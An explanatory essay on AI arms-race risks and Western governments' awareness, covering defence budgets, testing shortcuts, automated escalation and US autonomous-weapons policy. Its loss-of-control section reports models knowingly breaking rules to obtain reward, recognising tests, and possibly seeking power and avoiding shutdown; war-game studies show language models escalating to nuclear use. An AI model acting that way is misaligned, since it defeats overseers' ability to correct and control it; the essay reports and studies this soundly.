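# Are Western governments aware of the risks of an AI arms race?

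## What is an AI arms race, and how can one tell whether a government sees its dangers?

An AI arms race is a competition between states for superior artificial intelligence (AI) in which each state speeds up because the others do. The United States and China are the main competitors, and the competition covers both battlefield technology and the general-purpose models built by commercial companies. The phrase became more common after 2015, when a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They asked whether humanity would start a global AI arms race or prevent one. Opponents of military AI have since used the phrase as a warning, while promoters have used it to argue for developing the technology faster.

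A government worried about an AI arms race can fear that a rival will get ahead, or it can fear the harm that the competition itself may cause. It is hard to tell whether Western governments recognise the second danger, partly because the same words are used for both.

Here, "the West" means the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, the European Union and its members, and NATO as a body. Of these, only the United States is at the front of AI development, alongside China. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at the University of Cambridge, argues that talk of an arms race is harmful for everyone else because it reduces national policy to choosing a side in someone else's contest. A Canadian or Dutch minister may see the danger clearly but have little power over the pace of AI development.

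### Arms races and the security dilemma

In international relations, an arms race requires more than two states buying weapons at the same time. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined it as a simultaneous, abnormally fast rise in military spending by two or more states of roughly comparable strength whose foreign and defence policies are closely entangled. Their rivalry, rather than domestic politics, must drive the increase. By Wallace's figures, military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent and sometimes by 20 or 25. The classic cases are the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 and the Soviet-American nuclear race. Other scholars use a different threshold or none, but unusually rapid growth is a common element of their definitions.

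Arms races do not reliably end in war. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), the outcome depends largely on how bitter the rivalry is, whether the technology favours attack or defence, and whether the two sides are responding to each other or only modernising in parallel.

A security dilemma, which is a broader and more common condition, exists when steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the idea its best-known statement in 1978. Charles Glaser later pointed out that it did not explain why a state should suffer when its rival becomes less secure. The state may even gain, since a nervous rival may be easier to deter. The harm comes from the rival's response, because both sides may then spend heavily and end with the same balance of power, or bring about a kind of war that neither wanted. For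 example, Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War grew partly out of fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained a significant advantage.

Glaser also argued that competing is sometimes the rational choice even when the rival is sure to respond, while at other times restraint or arms control would serve a state better. A government may therefore fully understand the dilemma and still decide to compete, so continued racing does not by itself prove ignorance.

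### Two competitions under one name

The first of the two competitions concerns military AI, which armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. Governments buy this AI, set the requirements for it, decide how much testing is enough and give the order to deploy it.

The other concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, while governments help or hinder them through regulation, public money and export controls on advanced chips. Some participants hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, criticise scholars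 of international relations for concentrating overwhelmingly on narrower systems. In their view, the frontier competition has its own security dilemma. Each state has a reason to hurry if the first to reach superintelligence might dominate all the others. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

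A defence ministry with careful rules for autonomous weapons may have no view on the race to AGI, so evidence about one competition is not enough to draw conclusions about the other. But the two competitions share suppliers. Chatham House (2026), the British foreign-policy institute, finds that commercial AI firms are increasingly embedded in national defence and that investment in technology with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide.

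### The dispute over the label

Many specialists dislike the term "AI arms race". The best-known objection comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) makes two arguments. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and that its largest effects on national power may come through the civilian economy. The second is that military spending on AI falls short of Wallace's spending test. An outside estimate put American defence research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was far larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so counting it would have weakened the case for calling the race an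 "arms" race.

Others have reached the same conclusion. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, notes that observers of earlier races could count battleships or warheads to see who was ahead, whereas AI competition involves dozens of private firms seeking profit and has no agreed measure of success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for the competition as a whole. Many prefer "technology race", but scholars accept that such a race can include an arms race in military applications.

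The spending argument still holds when measured by total military budgets. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), calculates that American military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, to $954 billion, while China's rose by 7.4 per cent, to an estimated $336 billion. Neither country exceeded Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent growth. European spending did, rising by 14 per cent according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), but that total includes shells and salaries as well as software.

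Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon had requested $1.5 trillion for 2027, 42 per cent more than the year before. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and similar systems with American commandos. That is roughly 240 times the office's budget of $225.9 million the year before. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the request for new technologies and autonomous systems at $102.5 billion, of which $46 billion would buy government-owned AI infrastructure. The $102.5 billion is about 7 per cent of the total request, ten times the share that Scharre cited. The comparison is rough because the newer figure includes aircraft and factories, while the older one covers only research.

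Most of this money does not yet exist, because it depends on a separate $350 billion package whose prospects in early December 2026 were tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The ordinary spending bills offer far less. The Senate's draft adds $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, and the House's, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, provides $1 billion. Even the smaller sum is more than four times what the group had before. Total spending may also be a poor measure of a competition in software, since a state can spend many times more on autonomy without raising its overall budget.

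Politicians' and officials' language has changed more clearly than budgets have. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official, Michael Griffin, said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and argued, as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation". President Trump's version in 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Such statements bear on motive, the part of Wallace's definition that budgets cannot settle. Politicians now give rivalry as their reason for speed, though they may have other reasons too. Cruz was arguing against European-style regulation, and citing the Chinese threat helps him make that domestic case.

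Talk of an arms race in frontier AI may be premature. Rendall and colleagues think it "far from clear" that the United States and China are already racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and no open Chinese drive to build superintelligence first. The US government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to win above all else. They add that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe American claims that a race is under way.

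The argument that AI is a general-purpose technology remains sound, but the argument from spending has become weaker for autonomous systems and could fail altogether if Congress pays for the Pentagon's plans. The label matters less than the dispute suggests, because a government can be right to reject the term "arms race" and still face a danger. Scharre himself held that the security dilemma was real, and that even the belief in a race could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing.

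### The risk of losing and the risk of racing

The risk of losing is the harm a government expects if a rival gets ahead. The risk of racing is the harm that the competition itself causes, through skipped testing, accidents, escalation or loss of control. This harm can affect the winner as well as the loser.

Two American defence officials have each described one of these risks. Will Roper, then the Air Force's chief weapons buyer, described the risk of losing when he wrote in 2020, "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it." Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, described the other risk to an audience in 2016. He imagined that America's competitors let machines make decisions while American forces kept people in charge. If the machines decided faster, he asked, "even if they're bad, how would we respond?" The likely answer is to automate too, which would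 leave both sides depending on bad decisions made quickly.

An official strategy can, like Roper, argue for speed, and spend hundreds of pages listing Chinese laboratories, chips and drones, without addressing Work's question or considering what happens when the other side reads its own version and reaches the same conclusion. The number of times a government mentions China, or danger, is therefore a poor measure of its awareness of the risk of racing.

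General alarm about AI can also mislead. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that AI was at a "tipping point" and might advance faster than people could oversee it. Such a warning about the technology becomes a warning about racing only if a government says that competition between states makes the outcome more likely.

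### Four tests

Awareness comes in degrees, and four questions help to measure it:

1. Does the government name the risk of racing?
2. Has it studied that risk?
3. Has it given anyone the task of reducing it?
4. Has it accepted a cost to reduce it?

A government can easily name a danger while recognizing only part of it. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, warned in its final report that "deploying unsafe systems could risk inadvertent conflict escalation". But the warning was about Russia and China, whose systems the commission expected to be less well tested than American ones. To pass the first test fully, a government has to acknowledge that competition could make its own side careless.

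A study meets the second test only if it examines how states react to one another or how haste affects safety. A study of who is ahead does not count, however thorough. A borderline case is the assessment that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made at Congress's request in 2019. It found the Pentagon's testing "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". The case is borderline because RAND examined a weakness that racing would make worse, but not the race itself.

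The third test is whether an office or a named official has a duty and the means to carry it out. In May 2021, for instance, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the Pentagon to set up a framework for testing AI, which made people responsible for the reliability of American systems. Responsibility for how American choices affect Chinese ones is a separate job, and a government may have assigned only the first.

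The hardest test to fake is whether a government makes sacrifices, such as spending money, accepting delay, giving up a weapon or submitting to a binding limit. Scharre makes a related point about diplomacy, that "costly signals" such as real investment in safety research and testing may do more than declarations to convince other states that a government is sincere. Even then, the motive can be unclear. Armed forces want weapons that work, so a general might fund better testing without considering the security dilemma. The strongest evidence is a sacrifice that a government would not have made for its own convenience.

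A government can pass the tests out of order. It might give up a weapon for legal or moral reasons and so reduce the risk of an arms race without naming that risk.

All of this relies on public evidence, which has large gaps because defence ministries and intelligence agencies keep many of their assessments secret. A government that has published no study of the risks may have several it has not released. Officials may also choose not to discuss risks they see. Scharre suggests that American officials trying to push AI through a slow bureaucracy did not want to portray it as immature, and may have feared that talk of its risks would put engineers off working with the military. Failing the first two tests is therefore weaker evidence about a government's awareness than passing them.

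Speeches alone are weak evidence that a government sees the dangers. Lewis regards most declarations of an arms race as political tools that speakers use to seek funding, attack those in office or call for restraint. A minister's warning about an arms race deserves as much suspicion as a call to win one, until the government backs it with a budget or an order.

Officials in the same government also disagree, so its apparent view can depend on which official one asks. Two years after Griffin denied that the United States was in an AI arms race, Roper, who also worked at the Pentagon, warned of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

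## Why might racing be dangerous even for the side that wins?

Some of the harm from an AI arms race does not depend on who wins. A country that fields an unreliable weapon has to deal with the accidents it causes, a war between nuclear powers damages both, and an AI system that escapes its makers' control threatens them as well as everyone else.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) sorts the dangers into three sets. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. An actual race encourages cutting corners on safety and makes conflict more likely, whoever wins. Winning creates further dangers because someone then holds the power it brings.

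In *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay for Foreign Affairs, Scharre argued that talk of a race could set off a rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that countries had more to fear from this rush than from falling behind. He also told readers not to worry about a robot uprising, but later writers on superintelligence disagree.

### Testing cut short

Armed forces have good reasons to test their weapons, and in peacetime they usually do. The pressure to skip tests grows when a defence ministry believes that a rival is about to field something similar. Nobody knows the accident rate of a new technology, so its dangers are harder to explain to a minister than a rival's lead. Cancelling a test saves time immediately and does harm only if the system later fails in a way the test would have revealed.

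*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, as its main example. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under time pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift. The hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager admitted that a funding deadline had mattered more than complete testing. No foreign rival was involved, so the case shows only how haste affects testing, but a race would add another reason for haste.

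Armed forces also tolerate accidents that a civilian company could not. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents unrelated to war killed more than 5,000 American service members, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Slow procurement offers little protection. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

AI makes the problem harder because a system that learns from data can fail in ways its designers did not foresee. In 2017 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, doubted that the usual checks on software would work for deep neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) draws on a study by Geist and Lohn, who expected the greatest danger immediately after AI makes a new military capability possible, while errors and misunderstandings are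 still common. The side that fields a capability first enters this "break-in period" first, with the least experience.

### Machines reacting to machines

Haste can also affect the fighting itself. First, one side automates to save time and the other follows, which is the step Robert Work asked about in 2016. Eventually each side's automatic response triggers the other's, and the exchange runs faster than any officer can follow, although neither government chose this.

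Scharre compares this with financial markets, where programs trade in thousandths of a second and have contributed to "flash crashes", sudden and severe swings in price. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast. Two armies have no shared regulator, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves, preferably in advance.

Such a war would be hard to control and hard to stop. A president might order a ceasefire based on a situation that automated forces had already changed. However, the argument rests on an analogy, and armed forces have reason to resist the trend because commanders want control over their troops. Armed forces already let machines react on their own in a few narrow tasks, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a ship. The danger grows if competition pushes them to extend that practice to broader areas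 of war.

### AI near nuclear decisions

This loss of time matters most in a nuclear crisis, when leaders with minutes to decide will rely on whatever assessment a machine gives them. The machine may miss something a person would grasp by intuition, or an adversary may have manipulated it, and they will not have time to check. Leaders who rely on a machine this way could easily end up letting it decide.

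According to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, all the nuclear powers except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch. They think the temptation to automate would be greatest for a weaker state that was losing ground. Automation may also give a state an advantage in bargaining. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable when an automated system backs it, because a person has less chance to back down.

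AI could also weaken deterrence without having any role in launch decisions. A country deters nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to stop retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist, replies that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. But a state that believes its missiles are vulnerable has a reason to fire them early, even if it is wrong.

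The balance of power would also be harder to judge, because software cannot be counted like aircraft and measures of AI capability are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might have crippled one side's defences before a crisis began. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

### War games played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI would behave in such a crisis by having language models, the systems behind chatbots, play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early experiment with five models. In a simulated 14-day crisis, each of eight countries chose from 27 options, from negotiation to starting a war. All the models escalated, often suddenly, and the researchers found no predictable pattern.

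Payne, a strategist at King's College London, used a more elaborate design. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew.

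According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, models used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule worsened an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that after one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

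Payne's finding about deadlines is the most relevant to a race. GPT-5.2 was cautious in games with no time limit. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games and never won against another model. When the scenario set a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of the time. The deadlines came with particular storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the plot.

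Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far milder results. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and gave every version to eight models five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. They recommended threats more often, between 8 and 22 per cent of the time depending on the model.

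Much of the gap probably comes from how the studies were designed. Payne's models had an opponent, a reputation and a game to win, while those in the later study answered one multiple-choice question, with no opponent to respond. Neither study had people play the same scenarios for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues did so in 2024, with a war game between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

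The benchmark's more troubling result is that all five answers to an identical question about a crisis agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Results also differ between studies. Jensen and colleagues found nuclear options least common when models advised the United States, whereas *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* mentions a test in which models were most aggressive when playing that country.

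These experiments indicate what might happen if a government rushed to rely on a language model in a nuclear crisis before anyone had studied how the model behaves. They don't show that a government would let a model run one.

### Losing control of a system built in haste

For frontier AI, the worst outcome on the list is a system that its makers cannot control. Developers train a modern AI by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing its goals directly, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A system may therefore do well in training and pursue something else once it is in use. Rendall and colleagues report that current models sometimes knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, and that they can often tell when someone is testing them. In a far more capable system, such habits could be impossible to correct, because a system can reach almost any goal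 more easily if it has more power and nobody can switch it off.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a scheme from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith to show how racing adds to this risk. An actor's "safety range" is the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely, and its "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built or deployed. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research extends the range, while ordinary AI research advances the frontier. If the frontier is about to overtake the range, the only remedy is to hold the frontier back, which a state afraid of losing will not want to do.

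Racing also gives researchers less time to learn how to control each generation of AI before the next one arrives. They learn this partly by working with the systems themselves, so at every level of capability they know less about safety than they would at a slower pace. This assumes that safety research needs time with real systems and that extra money cannot fully replace that time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points to signs of this tradeoff in 2024, when several safety researchers left OpenAI and other leading laboratories, saying that deadlines for commercial products were taking precedence over safety. Those deadlines came from business pressure, though, not from rivalry between states.

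Researchers disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence the same year and concluded that nobody could be very confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none.

### A model of the race

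*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between speed and safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

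A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The highest capability a team can have is µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting safety, but when µ is small, a team can win by being reckless.

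Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of beating a rival rises by the size of the reduction divided by µ, and each such win is worth *s* × *e* to it, where *s* is its safety and *e* is the enmity between teams. But the reduction also makes disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

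The surprising result concerns information. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. It has to move fast enough that the runner-up sees no point in taking even greater risks to overtake it, which allows it a safety level equal to the lead divided by *e*. A narrow lead leaves room for very little caution. Teams that do not know how close the race is cannot react to its closeness. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

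| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives in this model. Sharing information can be better than each team knowing only its own strength, if enmity is low and recklessness greatly improves a team's chance of winning. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when both teams know each other's strength and 78 per cent when each knows only its own.

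Governments spend heavily to find out how far ahead or behind they are. If the model is right, good intelligence about a close rival could make both sides more reckless. But the model leaves out a great deal. Its teams move once, cannot negotiate and never learn from a small accident. It also considers only information about what rivals can do. Knowing what they are doing, such as whether they are keeping a promise to test, might make restraint easier. Armstrong and colleagues themselves point out that secrecy can undermine the trust that an agreement needs.

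### An illustration with two states

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how two sensible governments can reach a bad result. Two states are each developing a powerful AI, and each can be cautious or fast. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are cautious and 25 per cent if either is fast. For each state, a catastrophe is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that is fast alone wins 90 per cent of the time.

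| | *e* = 0.8 (bitter rivals) | *e* = 0.2 (mild rivals) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 0.57 each | 0.855 each |
| One fast, one cautious | 0.69 for the fast state, 0.21 for the cautious one | 0.735 for the fast state, 0.615 for the cautious one |
| Both fast | 0.45 each | 0.675 each |

Each of the bitter rivals does better by going fast, whatever it expects the other to do. Going fast is worth 0.69 rather than 0.57 if the other state is cautious, and 0.45 rather than 0.21 if the other state is fast. So both go fast and get 0.45, when they could both have had 0.57 by being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

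When two states are only mild rivals, each does best to be cautious if the other is, because its payoff is 0.855 rather than the 0.735 it would get by speeding up. If its rival speeds up, it still does best to speed up too. Reassuring each other could therefore be enough to keep both cautious. With these payoffs, a state should be cautious if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will be.

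The switch between the two situations comes at an enmity of *e* = 0.5. A government's view of the danger can also change its rational choice, even if relations do not improve. If the bitter rivals came to believe that haste carried a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe, going fast against a cautious rival would be worth only 0.55 to them, less than the 0.57 they get from joint caution.

### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

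In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions behind the case for racing to argue against it. Those who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else would follow from them.

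Racing could lead to war before anybody wins. An AI that gave one country a decisive advantage would have to be able to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack the project's data centres or chip factories, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing. It could also try to keep the project secret, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might hold back if they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

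Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. They find it hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research, unless the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. They worry more about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China already disputes. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents specialists' differing views on whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

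If AI would give the winner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous to its own makers if it escaped them. The advantage would be decisive only if it came in a sudden leap, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap would leave researchers no time to develop new methods of control.

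Even a superintelligence that stayed under human control could destroy the democracy the race was meant to defend. The few people in charge of it, in a company or a government, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democratic checks could survive such a concentration of power, especially if the project had been secret and rushed.

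If all this is true, they argue, the race is a trust dilemma like the one between the mild rivals above. They assume each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With those values, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than about an 11 per cent chance of its rival holding back too, so inspections would not have to be perfect. The conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, which reflects how dangerous they think even an unopposed project would be.

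Supporters of racing reply that a rival's victory would be worse still. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. His argument suits a technology investor, but it could still be right. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how it could be rational. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, that China is 20 per cent likely to go ahead if the US holds back, and that Chinese dominance would be no better than a loss of control. Washington will then choose to build. It would hold back if the chance of China going ahead fell below 10 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman put their hopes in ways of checking what China is doing.

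*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more pessimistic. In its model, the players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because they see the harm from coming second as unlimited. The two-state example has a milder version of the same problem. When one state is already fast, the other's caution does not reduce the 25 per cent risk and only makes its own defeat more likely. Fear of catastrophe restrains a government only if it thinks its own restraint will reduce the risk.

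A trust dilemma also requires both governments to believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no experience of it. That would make a preventive attack less likely but also remove the main reason to hold back from racing.

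## Did the United States recognise the danger before 2025?

Before 2025, American officials often wrote about AI weapons failing and crises escalating by accident, but they wrote much less about competition as a cause of either.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense adopted its first policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, before talk of an AI arms race became common. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people and things that commanders did not mean to hit.

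The directive allows autonomous weapons, but designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from two under secretaries of defence and one of the country's two highest-ranking officers, before formal development and again before entering service. In 2012 the exemptions from this review included supervised systems that protect a base or a crewed ship from sudden attack, provided they did not select people as targets.

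The Pentagon had clearly thought about accidents. Its testers had to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex surroundings, and the 2012 directive mentions "loss of control of the system" many times, sometimes meaning loss to hackers and sometimes with no qualification. But the directive covers only adversaries who try to defeat the weapon, not those who respond by fielding a hastily tested weapon of their own, a problem Robert Work raised four years later.

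In February 2020 the secretary of defence adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require the Pentagon's systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To meet the last two, the Pentagon must test a system throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A race would make both commitments harder to keep, but the principles do not mention competition or set a minimum amount of testing.

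The Department of Defense built these principles into a new version of the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the original, describes the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since 2012. An official quoted by the department called it "a clarification, not a major change". Supervised systems that defend drones and uncrewed boats no longer needed senior review, but an approved weapon now needed a fresh review if its algorithms, targets or missions changed substantially. Under the new text, reducing failures means lowering the risk to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than as low as possible.

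An arms race would put most strain on the waiver, which lets the deputy secretary of defence excuse a weapon from the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Officials could easily argue that a rival's new weapon creates such a need, so the review would be easiest to avoid when they are under the most pressure to hurry. The 2012 waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver omits that restriction, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews.

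Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and buying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has never explained what "appropriate levels" of judgment are. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA, which the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes has been active in drone warfare abroad.

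These criticisms concern the strength of the rules, but the directive is still evidence that the Pentagon was aware of the risk of accidents. It gave named officials a duty to prevent them, and the Pentagon accepted some delay to do so. The directive did not make anyone responsible for considering how other states would react to American weapons.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) considered other states' reactions while urging the government to move much faster. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work was his deputy. Its 15 members also included executives from Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) describes the commission's work as, from the start, a drive to secure American leadership in a competition to turn advances in AI into weapons.

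NSCAI's *Final Report* opens with the "race for AI supremacy". The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*. "To win in AI we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership," Schmidt said in remarks carried by the Times Free Press. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had urged the commission to balance the pursuit of advantage against "the dangers of international arms races".

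The commissioners addressed part of that danger in NSCAI's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, warning that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons could lead to "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability". Just Security, an online forum on national-security law, lists the causes they identified: systems could fail or interact in unknown ways, people could struggle to work with them, and faster fighting would leave less time to calm a crisis.

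The commissioners mostly expected the carelessness to come from America's competitors. They judged that existing Pentagon procedures could ensure safe and reliable weapons, even though two years earlier RAND had criticised the Pentagon's testing. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and advised the government to tell allies that joining one could make it harder for their forces to operate with American forces.

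The commissioners reasoned quite differently about nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare publicly that only people could authorise a nuclear attack, and to press Russia and China to do the same. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they would still help, because a country that trusted others not to automate their nuclear forces would have less reason to automate its own. The American promise could also reduce rivals' fear of a surprise strike by the United States. Here the commissioners recognised that American technology might frighten other states into doing something dangerous, which is the core of the security dilemma.

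They called the situation "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but their argument fits a trust dilemma better, because reassurance alone would not resolve a prisoner's dilemma. They also thought AI should help with early warning, for example by detecting launches and weeding out false alarms. Under the promise they proposed, a president with the sole authority to launch might therefore still depend on a machine's assessment.

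The commission also recommended practical steps to reduce the risk:

- The United States should discuss AI and crises in its existing security talks with Russia, and set up similar talks with China, which had resisted them for nearly a decade.
- Those talks could lead to confidence-building measures, such as notifications or hotlines, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what states may build.
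- The Pentagon and the Department of Energy should develop ways to show other countries that an AI weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

The last proposal responded to a problem with verification, which means checking that another party keeps its commitments. The commissioners believed that binding limits on AI weapons would probably require verification, but that it was not yet possible.

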